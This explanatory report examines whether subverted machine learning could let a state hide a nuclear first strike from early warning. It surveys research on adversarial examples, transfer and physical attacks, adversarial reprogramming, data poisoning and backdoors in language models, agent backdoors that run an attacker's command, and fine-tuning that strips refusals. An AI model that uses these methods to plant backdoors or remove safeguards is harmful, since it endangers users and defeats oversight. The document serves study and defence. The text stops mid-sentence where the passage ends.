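# The Subversion of Machine Learning and Nuclear Early Warning

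## What is the argument that a subverted AI could invite a nuclear first strike?

Nuclear early warning is the network of satellites, radars, software and people that detects a missile attack and reports it to a country's leaders. Machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which software learns from examples, could speed up this work by picking out launches in the sensor data. It would also add a known weakness, because an adversary can sometimes deliberately cause such software to give a wrong answer. Some analysts fear that a state would be more willing to launch an attack if it thought it could make a rival's warning system miss it.

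In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a RAND Corporation paper, Geist and Lohn (2018) warned that a state might consider a nuclear first strike "a viable option" if it believed it could stop a rival's AI from recognising the attack. They wrote that small efforts to subvert machine learning had produced outsized effects in numerous demonstrations, and that "some researchers" thought the weakness was pervasive and expected it to last for years. In their example, an attacker is convinced that it has found a pattern of launches and trajectories that the AI will classify as safe, even when the missiles are already on their way. Geist and Lohn were looking ahead to 2040, and the AI in their example advises people and has no connection to the launchers.

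### What an attacker would gain by hiding a strike

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making certain that the attacker would suffer unacceptable harm in return. In *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, Cortino and Murphy (2026) stress that the threat of retaliation works only if the country's forces can strike back under any circumstances. During the Cold War both superpowers could do so, and strategists called the result mutual assured destruction.

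A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them. A second strike is the retaliation, and a country's second-strike force is the weapons it expects to survive the attack. These are usually submarines and missiles on mobile launchers, because they are hard to find. Missiles in fixed silos are easier targets.

A country with vulnerable missiles can try to save them by launching on warning, firing after it detects an attack but before the warheads arrive. (Geist and Lohn call this launching under attack.) The alternative is to ride out the attack and retaliate with whatever survives. Launching on warning leaves little time. Cortino and Murphy put the flight time of the first Soviet intercontinental missiles to the United States at less than thirty minutes, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) reports analysts'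 estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information, review the options and decide.

If the warning system failed to recognise the attack, nobody would give the order to launch, and the missiles would still be in their silos when the warheads landed. A country that had planned to ride out the attack would lose much less from the same failure. How much an attacker gains from a hidden strike therefore depends on the victim's plans, which can change. Geist and Lohn described Russia as moving towards launch on warning because its leaders had come to doubt that their mobile missiles could survive an American attack.

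### How a learned system is trained and used

Programmers write the rules of ordinary software by hand, but for a learned system they collect examples, such as a large set of infrared sensor readings, each labeled "launch" or "no launch". The model is a long list of numbers, called weights, that turns a reading into an answer. During training, a procedure compares the model's answers with the labels and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, going over the whole set many times. In use, the weights normally stay fixed, and the model gives an answer for each new reading, often with a figure for its confidence.

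Nobody writes a definition of a launch into a machine-learning warning system. The model relies on whatever patterns happened to separate the labels in its training examples, and an input that breaks those patterns can mislead it. The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) also points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that there is no large collection of real nuclear attacks to learn from, so developers would have to train on simulated ones. Geist and Lohn wrote that an adversary could target the computers, the training data or the inputs.

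### The five links

Geist and Lohn did not number the steps of their argument. Laid end to end, there are five.

1. **Learned systems are easy to subvert.** A small effort by an adversary is enough to make them give a wrong answer.
2. **They will stay so for years.** The weakness belongs to machine learning in general, and engineers will not soon remove it.
3. **Early warning will depend on them.** If AI has no part in recognising an attack, fooling it gains the attacker nothing.
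4. **A rival may come to believe that it can hide a strike.** It thinks it knows what the AI will overlook.
5. **That belief would make a strike look viable.** The attacker expects to escape retaliation, or at least enough of it to take the risk.

The support for these steps is uneven. Geist and Lohn could support the first with published attacks on image recognition and other learning algorithms. The second was a forecast. They inferred the third from a wider trend, because they thought AI would "almost certainly" gain prominence in decisions about escalation and even launch. The experts they consulted disagreed about this, and the split seemed to be generational. Some were convinced that people would never let a computer influence such choices, while others could easily imagine growing comfortable with it. Even if leaders do come to consult AI, it would not follow that a warning system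 would depend on AI so heavily that it fails when the AI fails. The fourth and fifth steps were hypothetical, with no historical case to support them.

Links 1 to 3 concern machines, and links 4 and 5 concern what people believe about them. Geist and Lohn held that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on adversaries' perceptions as on what the technology can do. A state could attack because it wrongly believed a rival's warning software was vulnerable, so proof that the system is robust removes the danger only if the potential attacker believes it. The argument also fails if the system has a real flaw but the potential attacker doubts it could exploit that flaw during a strike.

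The RAND paper discusses the hidden strike in only a few sentences. Six days after RAND announced the paper, Lohn and Geist (2018), who wrote it, summarised their concerns for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?* They repeated that AI is "surprisingly simple to trick" when an adversary controls some of the inputs, such as the paint on a vehicle before someone photographs it, but they gave this as a reason to distrust machines as strategic advisers. In discussing first strikes, they described the danger of AI that finds a rival's missiles and submarines and did not mention an attack that early warning misses.

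### Two kinds of stability

Geist and Lohn distinguish first-strike stability from crisis stability. By their definition, first-strike stability exists when no state can attack out of the blue without significant fear of devastating retaliation. Crisis stability is about keeping a confrontation that has already begun, like those over Berlin and Cuba in the early 1960s, from escalating. A policy can improve one while damaging the other. The threat of overwhelming, automatic retaliation is the best guard against a surprise attack, but they call the same arrangement "a recipe for disaster" in a crisis.

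Other writers draw the distinction differently. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) observes that supporters of "strategic stability", the umbrella term, never settled on one definition. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) says first-strike stability exists if, in a crisis, neither superpower perceives the other as motivated to strike first. It measures this stability by comparing what a superpower would lose by striking first with what it could lose by waiting and risking an enemy first strike.

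The hidden-strike argument bears on both conditions. The prospect of a hidden strike directly threatens first-strike stability in Geist and Lohn's sense, because it removes the fear of retaliation. Kent and his colleagues compared the danger of striking first with the danger of waiting. In a crisis, the prospect of a hidden strike would make striking first seem less dangerous. It could also make waiting seem more dangerous to a country that suspected its warning system could no longer detect an attack.

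Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, offered a formula that shows where such a belief would do its work:

S(T) = 1 − ∫ P(x;T) F(x) dx

Here S(T) is the probability that no first strike happens during a period T. P(x;T) is the chance that the world enters situation x in that time, and F(x) is the chance that at least one side in that situation strikes. Davis called the formula notional, and nobody knows the values. A belief that a strike can go unseen would raise F(x), and small increases add up over many crises. In an invented example, twenty separate crises with a 1 per cent risk each carry about an 18 per cent risk of at least one first strike. If the belief doubled the risk in each crisis to 2 per cent, the total would be about 33 per cent.

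Davis also distinguished leaders who see an incentive to strike from leaders who feel compelled to. In most of the paths to a first strike that he sketched, leaders acted out of desperation and fatalism, with little calculation. The fifth link, as Geist and Lohn put it, is mainly about incentive, because the attacker strikes expecting to get away with it.

### The workshops behind the paper

RAND gathered the expert opinion for the paper at three workshops in May and June 2017. The first, in Santa Monica, had 16 participants, many of them RAND researchers on nuclear or AI-related subjects. They worked through imagined futures, including a resurgent Russia and a regional nuclear war that begins with the collapse of North Korea. The second, in San Francisco, had 19 participants. Seven said they worked in AI, five in national security, three in both and four in neither. The third, near Washington,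 had 15 participants. Eight focused on nuclear issues and five on AI, though most of those five worked on policy rather than the technology.

Geist and Lohn therefore use "some researchers" to describe opinion in a small, invited group. They did not survey the field or count how many participants held the view. They also did not name anyone, because the meetings followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it.

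The paper comes closest to identifying the argument's source in its account of the San Francisco meeting. One group there, made up mostly of nuclear-security experts, concluded that AI could enable a state to track and target its rival's retaliatory forces. A second group, which included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, disagreed. In that technique, one neural network learns to make fakes that another has to classify. The second group held that most learning techniques are inherently vulnerable to manipulation, and that a state could exploit this to keep its launchers hidden. This is the same technical claim as in links 1 and 2, but the group used it to explain why a state would still be able to retaliate. Participants also worried about an adversary subverting an AI that advises leaders, but the paper's accounts of the three meetings don't mention any discussion of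 hiding an attack from early warning.

The policy specialists at the third workshop discussed these techniques but reached no consensus. Geist and Lohn suspected that most of the specialists did not know the technical details. They also suspected that the attendees cared more about AI safety than most of their colleagues did, so the least worried view may have been underrepresented.

### Complacents, Alarmists and Subversionists

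Geist and Lohn sorted the opinions they heard into three camps. The camp they called Complacents expected AI to make nuclear forces somewhat more efficient and transparent but otherwise change little. They tended to think more about technology than strategy. They doubted that AI could tell real launchers from decoys even by 2040, because the data would be too poor. They also thought that interpreting signs of escalation was so broad a task that a machine better than people at it would be better at everything else too. If they are right, link 3 is the weak one, at least as long as militaries share their low opinion of AI's abilities.

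Alarmists expected AI to make existing forces vulnerable or to upset the strategic balance. Some would never entrust any part of a nuclear decision to an algorithm, and a few had watched earlier attempts go badly. Alarmists also argued that an AI can do harm merely by seeming effective. If a country believes its rival can find all its launchers, it may strike before it loses them, or build more weapons, even if the rival's system barely works.

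The Subversionists were concerned that an adversary could fool the AI, and they drew opposite conclusions depending on what the AI was used for. If it is used to find hidden missiles, and the missiles' owner is confident of fooling it, the owner can trust its second-strike force again and stability returns. But if the AI is used to detect an attack, an attacker's confidence that it can fool the system is destabilising.

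Geist later emphasised AI's stabilising effects. Lin's (2025) review of Geist's 2023 book, both titled *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, reports the book's argument that states will take countermeasures as AI exposes their forces, and that AI may help most with those countermeasures. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* uses the phrase "fog of war machine" to sum up his position that AI can aid deception and that deterrence can hold under those conditions.

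*Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites the RAND paper on the danger that adversaries could subvert decisions involving AI. In *Out of the Loop Again*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) note that a missed attack may make a first strike more likely to succeed, but they do so while arguing in AI's favour, since better software could also make such misses rarer. Horowitz (2026) accepts that adversaries might hack or spoof an early-warning algorithm, but thinks that militaries have strong reasons to test for such flaws and to keep people in charge. He finds that AI's place in nuclear systems is still too new for evidence to settle the dispute.

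## How can a machine learning system be subverted or reprogrammed?

The argument for a hidden first strike begins with the claim that an attacker can subvert a learned system with little effort. Geist and Lohn named the system's inputs, training data and computers as targets. Later experiments showed that an attacker can also make a model perform a new task by adding a fixed pattern to its inputs, or retrain it on new examples. The effort required depends mostly on what the attacker must first gain access to. Some attacks require only control over what appears in front of a camera, while others require the model's weights or a position inside the organisation that trains it.

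### Altered inputs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often only slightly, so that a trained model misjudges it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses simple arithmetic to explain how changes too small to notice can add up to a large error.

They started with a model much simpler than a neural network. It takes n numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the results to get a score:

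w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A score above some threshold gives one label, and a score below it gives the other. Suppose an attacker can change each input by at most a small amount, ε. Changing one input by ε moves the score by ε times that input's weight. If the attacker raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative one, all these movements push the score the same way. The total shift is

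ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

or ε times the sum of the absolute weights. No other set of changes within the limit can move the score further.

Suppose the n weights all have the same size, m, and their squares add up to 1. Then nm² = 1, so m = 1/√n, and the largest shift is ε × n × 1/√n, or ε√n. By changing each number by ε = 0.05, the attacker can shift the score by 5 in a model with 10,000 inputs, but only by about 0.27 in a model with 30. If the original score was 2 above the threshold, the attack could change the label in the larger model but not in the smaller one.

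Random noise does far less damage because most of the changes cancel out. If every input moved up or down by 0.05 at random, the score would typically shift by only about 0.05, however many inputs there were. With 10,000 inputs, the deliberate attack shifts the score 100 times as far as noise of the same size. A model that handles noisy data well in testing can therefore still fail when it is attacked.

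Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, using images of 784 pixels with brightness values from 0 to 1. The model mislabelled 1.6 per cent of the original images, and 99 per cent after the researchers changed each pixel's brightness by 0.25 in whichever direction most increased the model's error. The change is large for a single pixel, but people can still read the digits easily because the originals are almost pure black and white.

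A deep network passes its inputs through many layers, so an attacker can't work out which way to move each pixel from a single list of weights. The researchers found the directions with a calculation already used in training, which works out how the network's error would change if each weight changed slightly. The same calculation can be done for each pixel. They moved every pixel by ε in whichever direction increased the error, and called this the fast gradient sign method. At ε = 0.25, one network mislabelled 89.4 per cent of the altered digits. Its average confidence in those wrong answers was 97.6 per cent, so high confidence does not show that an input is genuine. On a colour photograph, a change of 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, was enough to alter the label.

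Researchers disagree about whether the linear arithmetic explains the weakness of deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the networks it measured behaved less linearly in the direction of the attack than in a random direction, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. The ε√n formula is exact for the linear model above and only a rough guide for deep networks, but the attack works on both.

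### Attacks that transfer between models

The gradient method requires the model's weights, which a defender would normally keep secret. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) demonstrates an attack that doesn't need them. The researchers uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits to MetaMind, an online service that trained a classifier on them. The service didn't reveal the classifier's design or weights, and returned only a label for each image the researchers sent.

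The researchers began with 150 images of digits and asked MetaMind's service to label them. They trained a substitute network on the answers, then made new images by slightly altering the old ones in the directions that changed the substitute's output fastest. They had the service label the new images and repeated the process for six rounds. Finally, they used the gradient method on the substitute, whose weights they knew, and sent the altered images to MetaMind's classifier, which mislabelled 84.24 per cent of them.

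Even a fairly inaccurate substitute can work, because it only needs to place the boundaries between labels roughly where the target does. In another run, the researchers started with 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. The resulting network classified only 67 per cent of test digits correctly, compared with about 95 per cent for MetaMind's, yet 78.72 per cent of the attacks still worked.

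Papernot and his colleagues also attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, which mislabelled 96.19 and 88.94 per cent of the altered images. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that 800 queries were enough for these attacks, and that adversarial examples carried over between quite different kinds of learner, such as neural networks and decision trees.

Geist and Lohn relied on this research when they wrote that even a well-protected AI could be vulnerable, because the attacker needs no access to the trained system. The attackers in these experiments didn't need the system's weights, but they did send hundreds of queries to the target system and see its outputs, and a military is unlikely to let a rival do that with its warning software. Geist and Lohn also accepted that the attack might be harder in a nuclear setting, where an adversary may have to move forces or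 issue statements in a particular pattern instead of editing pixels.

More recent attacks do not need the queries either. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, altered photographs so that commercial AI models would describe them as pictures of something else. For each of 1,000 photographs, they chose a second image whose content they wanted the model to report. They then adjusted the photograph until five openly available models represented it internally much as they represented the second image. No colour value changed by more than 16/255, or about 6 per cent of its range.

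They then asked commercial models to describe the altered photographs. Another AI model compared each description with that of the intended image, and the researchers counted a similarity score of at least 0.5 as a success. The attack succeeded 75.0 per cent of the time on average against six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Earlier attacks tested on the same models had success rates ranging from 0.1 per cent for the weakest to 58.9 per cent for the best. In August 2026 the researchers tried their attack on five newer models from the same companies, and it succeeded 66.7 per cent of the time on average.

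The definition of success matters just as much. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tests a similar attack with a stricter threshold of 0.9, and its success rates against commercial models range from about 3 to 15 per cent. Pushing an unfamiliar model towards roughly the wrong subject is much easier than controlling exactly what it reports. This distinction would matter less for a system that can answer only "launch" or "no launch", because the only wrong answer about a real launch is "no launch", which is what the attacker wants.

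### Physical objects that fool sensors

All of these attackers edited the image itself. An attacker who can change only the object in front of the camera has a harder task, because a finely tuned pattern tends to stop working when the angle, distance or lighting changes. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues built these variations into the search for a pattern. At every step, their program rendered the object in a batch of random poses, with random lighting and camera noise, then adjusted the surface colours to work well on average across the batch.

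The researchers used this method to colour a 3D-printed turtle so that an image classifier would label it a rifle, a target they had picked at random. They photographed the turtle 100 times from different viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16 and labelled it a turtle in only 2. It labelled ordinary prints of the same turtle correctly every time. For a baseball coloured to be labelled an espresso, the attack succeeded in 59 photographs out of 100. The researchers knew the classifier's weights. They found that an object generally needed larger changes to its surface to fool the classifier under a wider range of conditions. The approach also extends to infrared, where *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* (2023) reports success rates above 90 per cent against thermal-camera detectors of pedestrians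 and vehicles.

Commercial products have been harder to fool. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) reproduced published attacks that hide traffic signs from software and tested them on four car models from popular brands. The attacks worked well on the academic software that the original researchers had used. On the cars, 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack and vehicle had no effect, though an attack that did work could work every time. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers.

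One likely reason is that once a car had recognised a sign, it stored the result until it had driven past. An attacker trying to hide a sign therefore had to hide it in every check the car made. Suppose an attack hides a sign in 90 per cent of checks, and the car makes 20 independent checks as it approaches. The chance of hiding the sign throughout is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. Faking a sign is much easier under the same rule, because the attacker has to succeed only once. An attack that works in 10 per cent of checks has about an 88 per cent chance of working at least once in 20 checks.

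In reality successive looks are similar, so the gap would be narrower. But Wang and colleagues proved that hiding a sign from such a system is never easier than faking one. When they took the system's memory into account, some hiding attacks that had seemed to succeed 50 to 90 per cent of the time succeeded 6.6 per cent of the time or less, even though the attacker knew the model's weights. The same reasoning applies to any system that watches an object over time and remembers each detection.

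### Adversarial reprogramming

Adversarial reprogramming makes a model perform a different task without changing its weights, whereas most adversarial examples make it perform its original task badly. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) demonstrated the attack on six networks trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection.

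The simplest task was counting squares. The researchers placed small pictures, each containing between one and ten white squares, in the middle of larger images. Around every picture they put the same frame of coloured pixels, which they called the adversarial program. They also gave ten of the network's existing labels new meanings, so that "white shark" stood for three squares and "ostrich" for ten.

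To find a frame that worked, they fed in example pictures and measured how much probability the network gave to the right label. They then used the gradient to adjust the frame's pixels, and repeated this for up to 300,000 steps, depending on the task. Leaving aside a small term that keeps the frame's values in check, they searched for the frame P that minimises

−log Pr(h(y) | X + P)

where X is the large image with the small picture in its centre, y is the right answer to the new task, and h(y) is the old label that stands for that answer. They found a separate frame for each network and each task. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the six networks. Guessing would score about 10 per cent on every task.

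| New task | Accuracy across the six networks |
|---|---|
| Counting squares | 97.6–99.99% |
| Reading handwritten digits | 95.0–97.5% |
| Reading digits with their pixels shuffled | 96.8–97.2% |
| Sorting small photographs into ten classes | 58.6–69.1% |
| Reading digits, using networks with random weights | 10.3–93.3% |

Shuffling a digit's pixels destroys any resemblance to a photograph, so the networks' success with shuffled digits cannot come from similarity between the old and new tasks. Training did matter, since five of the six untrained networks scored below 46 per cent, although Elsayed and colleagues thought this might be only because random weights are badly scaled. Accuracy fell when they made the pattern almost invisible or hid both the pattern and the digit inside an ordinary photograph.

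A linear model would be immune to this attack. Its score for each label would be the sum of one part that depends on the picture and another that depends on the frame. Since the frame never changes, its part would be the same for every picture. That could push the model towards one label, but it couldn't change how the picture affects the score. Adversarial reprogramming therefore depends on the non-linear behaviour of deep networks, which ordinary adversarial examples don't require.

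The attacker needs the weights to design the frame, and must control the input. The attacker must also be the one who reads the output, because nobody else knows what the labels now mean. These conditions suit someone who wants to steal computing power. Elsayed and his colleagues imagined an attacker making an online photo service solve the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out automated accounts.

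Reprogramming a model to do a new task would be of little use to someone trying to hide an attack, because the officers at a warning centre would still read its labels in the usual way. The attacker would instead want a pattern that pushes every input towards the same harmless answer. Such patterns exist. Elsayed and his colleagues mention a patch that makes many image models report a toaster when the patch is in view, but it is an ordinary adversarial example and doesn't give the model a new task.

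People also speak loosely of "reprogramming" an AI when they mean retraining it, rewriting its code or talking a chatbot out of its rules. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) sets out the strict meaning. If a network performs a task F and the attacker wants it to perform a task G, the attacker has to find two translations, one for the inputs and one for the outputs, such that

G ≈ h_out ∘ F ∘ h_in

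Read from right to left, this means translating the new question into an input the network accepts, running the network unchanged, and translating its answer back. Retraining changes F, so it falls outside the definition. The strict term has also been used in nuclear security, though for power plants rather than missiles. *Autonomous System Subversion Tactics* (Spirito, Gomez et al., 2022) lists six attack scenarios for small reactors, including the adversarial reprogramming of a video system that guards access to nuclear material.

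### Poisoned training data and backdoors

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts some of the examples used to train a model, and the training process builds the flaw into the model's weights. An attacker can use poisoning to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor because they are unlikely to contain the trigger.

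*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly the same as language models and their training text grow. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the text that models first learn from, which would make large models safer because they learn from much more text. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each of these documents began normally, then contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

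The attack was meant to make a model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The researchers measured this with perplexity, a score for how unpredictable text is. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text had visibly broken down. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text for the largest models, which were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

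Gibberish is a crude effect. Souly and colleagues also found, in a related experiment, that further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous backdoor, meant to make an AI agent run an attacker's command on its user's computer whenever a trigger appeared. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the initial training text of three models, then put each model through three further stages of clean training, as a developer would.

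The backdoor survived in all three models and was strongest in the largest. When the trigger was ordinary-looking text, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, ran the command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7 per cent of the test requests, compared with 13.1 per cent for the smallest, with 600 million weights. When the trigger was made of rare characters, the rate was only 10.5 per cent even in the largest model. The poisoned models almost never ran the command without the trigger, and they scored within one percentage point of clean models on standard tests of ability.

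Hu and colleagues set the amount of poison as a share of the text rather than as a number of documents, so their study doesn't directly test the earlier finding. The quantities are similar, though. Their attack still sometimes worked on the largest model when the poison was only 0.0005 per cent of the text, or about 500,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads). The 250 documents in the earlier study contained about 420,000 tokens.

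Both teams studied models that learn from text on the public web, where anyone can publish. A military would collect most of its sensor data itself, but Geist and Lohn suggested that an insider or a hacker could replace some of it, or that an adversary could plant false samples in open data that the developers use. They also described a method that requires no access, in which an adversary deliberately behaves in ways that set false precedents.

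Suppose a state holds the same unusual naval exercise every spring, and no attack follows. A rival labels its records of the exercise "harmless", and a model trained on those records learns to treat the pattern as harmless. Then one spring, the state uses the exercise as cover for an attack. Every label was correct when written, so an audit of the labels would find no errors.

This would be slow, and the rival's analysts could see all of it. The attacker would also have to guess which records the rival trains on and make the real attack look enough like the rehearsals. Geist and Lohn offered no experiment to support the idea. The language-model studies don't test it either, because the researchers wrote the poisoned examples themselves.

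Even a thorough inspection may not find a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a customer who pays a dishonest contractor to train a classifier. The paper's first construction works with any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The contractor adds a component that looks for a valid signature in the fine detail of each input and changes the classifier's answer only if it finds one.

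A customer who tests this classifier without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one input that reveals the backdoor, which cryptographers consider infeasible. The contractor has the key and can get the answer they want by slightly changing any input.

A customer who can read the model's internals might still notice the extra component. The second construction prevents this in a few simple kinds of model, including some networks with a single hidden layer. The contractor tampers only with the random numbers used in training, and no practical test of the finished weights can reveal the tampering, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as they appear. The proofs show that a clean test record can't rule out a backdoor. They don't show that every backdoor is undetectable, and they don't extend the second, stronger result to modern deep networks.

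### Retraining

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on new examples. Developers use it to adapt a model to a particular job, but it can also undo earlier training. Most of the evidence for this comes from language models, which developers train to refuse dangerous requests.

A small amount of further training can remove those refusals. In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) removed them from fifteen models by training each on a single prompt. The model wrote several answers to the prompt, a second model scored them by how fully they complied, and the training made the more compliant answers more likely. Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects far from the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. Afterwards it gave harmful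 or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The original model never gave such answers to those questions.

An attacker may be able to subvert a model by poisoning its fine-tuning data, without running the fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues poisoned the examples used to fine-tune an 8-billion-weight Llama model, so that it kept refusing harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the total. They repeated some of these experiments on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. They noted that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary might infiltrate.

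Retraining a subverted model on clean data doesn't reliably repair it. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the backdoor in the largest model worked for 92.0 per cent of requests after the first stage of clean fine-tuning, 91.3 per cent after the second and 92.7 per cent after the third. The trigger had little effect until the first stage taught the model the format in which it would receive instructions.

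An attacker who could retrain a missile detector could use false labels to train it to ignore whatever they chose. To do this, they would normally have to overwrite the working system's weights or control the channel through which its developers send updates. Sending the model inputs does not retrain it, because the weights normally stay fixed in use. A system that keeps learning from new data is an exception, because its inputs become training examples. Retraining a stolen copy would leave the original unchanged, although the copy would help an attacker design adversarial examples.

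### Ordinary hacking

An attacker who has already broken into the computers may have no reason to alter the model. Geist and Lohn pointed out that an intruder could change the data as it enters the AI, as it leaves, or between the output and the display. If the intruder changes the incoming data, the model may correctly analyse a false picture. If the intruder changes the output or the display, people see something other than the model's correct answer. Tests of the model would not reveal a fault in either case.

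According to *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), one version of the Stuxnet computer worm recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings at Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz. It replayed them in a loop while it interfered with the centrifuges, so the plant seemed to its operators to be running normally. The plant's controls involved no machine learning, and the same trick would threaten any computerised warning system, so ordinary hacking is a weak reason to worry about AI in particular.

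Learned systems give a hacker more to attack. Spirito and colleagues, writing about automated reactors, say the obvious targets include the training and test data and the places where developers design and train the models. Geist and Lohn expected any AI in the nuclear enterprise to be carefully protected, but also to attract determined attackers.

### How the routes compare

The table sets out what each attack requires, when the attacker has to act, and how easily a defender might notice.

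| Route | Access the attacker needs | Timing | Ease of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered input, with known weights | The weights and control of the input | While the model is in use | Hard to see, since the changes can be invisible to people |
| Altered input, by transfer | Control of the input and a similar model, and in some attacks many queries to the target | Preparation on other models, then while the target is in use | Hard to see in the input, but large numbers of queries can stand out |
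| Physical object | An object that the sensor will observe, and the weights or a similar model | While the model is in use | Often visible to a person close by |
| Adversarial reprogramming | The weights, control of the input and sight of the output | While the model is in use | Easy if the pattern is a bold frame, harder if the attacker hides it |
| Poisoning or a backdoor | Some of the training data, or the training process | Before the model enters service | Hard, because the model passes normal tests, and infeasible for some backdoors |
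| False precedents | None, but the rival has to record the behaviour and train on it | Months or years before the attack | The behaviour is in plain view, but every label is true |
| Retraining | The ability to overwrite the weights, or control of the update channel | After the original training | Easy if the defender compares the weights with a trusted copy, hard if the change arrives as an official update |
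| Ordinary hacking | The computers, networks or displays | At any time | Depends on the security of the computers, since tests of the model show nothing |

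## Can these attacks be stopped, or will the weakness last?

In 2018 Geist and Lohn wrote that subversion was likely to remain an effective option "for a long time to come". This forecast is the second step in the argument, and eight years later it has held up. Engineers can make an image classifier much harder to fool, but the best ones still make many mistakes under attack, and researchers have broken dozens of other published defences. This evidence comes from photographs, board games and language models, so it bears only indirectly on missile-warning sensors.

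### Training a model on attacks

Adversarial training is the defence that has worked best on images. The trainer attacks the model throughout its training and teaches it to give the right answer anyway. *Auto-ART* (2026) credits Madry and colleagues with writing this as a problem in two parts:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here x is a training image, y is its correct label, θ is the model's weights and L measures the error. The inner part searches for the change δ that most increases the error without altering any pixel by more than ε. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered images.

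The inner search is too hard to solve exactly for a large network. Trainers approximate it by taking several small steps along the gradient and pulling back any pixel that has changed by more than ε. They repeat the search for each update, because changing the weights changes which attacks work. If the search takes three steps, each update needs about four gradient calculations instead of one.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected results for 186 defended models from RobustBench, a public ranking that tests every model with the same four attacks. The table shows the most robust model for each of three image collections. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small pictures in 10 and 100 classes. The last column gives the share of the model's correct answers that the attack overturned.

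| Image collection | Largest change to a pixel | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Correct answers overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | about 20% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | about 40% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | about 21% |

These models are far better than undefended ones. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that an attacker could often reduce a model to random guessing, even on tasks where it was normally more accurate than people. But changing each pixel's brightness by less than 2 per cent can still overturn a fifth of the best ImageNet model's correct answers, and an attack designed for that model might succeed more often than the four standard ones. These are the best measured results, but RobustBench's newest model dates from 2024, so engineers could perhaps do better now.

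Defended models also do worse when nobody is attacking them. Bunzel compared the 30 defended ImageNet models with ordinary models of the same design, and the defended ones scored 8.5 percentage points lower on average on unaltered photographs. A similar loss in a warning system would mean more missed launches or more false alarms, even when nobody was tampering with its inputs.

The protection is also narrow, because the model has learned to resist one kind of change. *Auto-ART* cites a test of 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths, in which worst-case accuracy was below that of random guessing.

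A model can resist small changes and still sort images quite differently from a person. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which pairs of adversarially trained classifiers disagreed. One classifier might label a picture a lion and the other a race car. They then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels.

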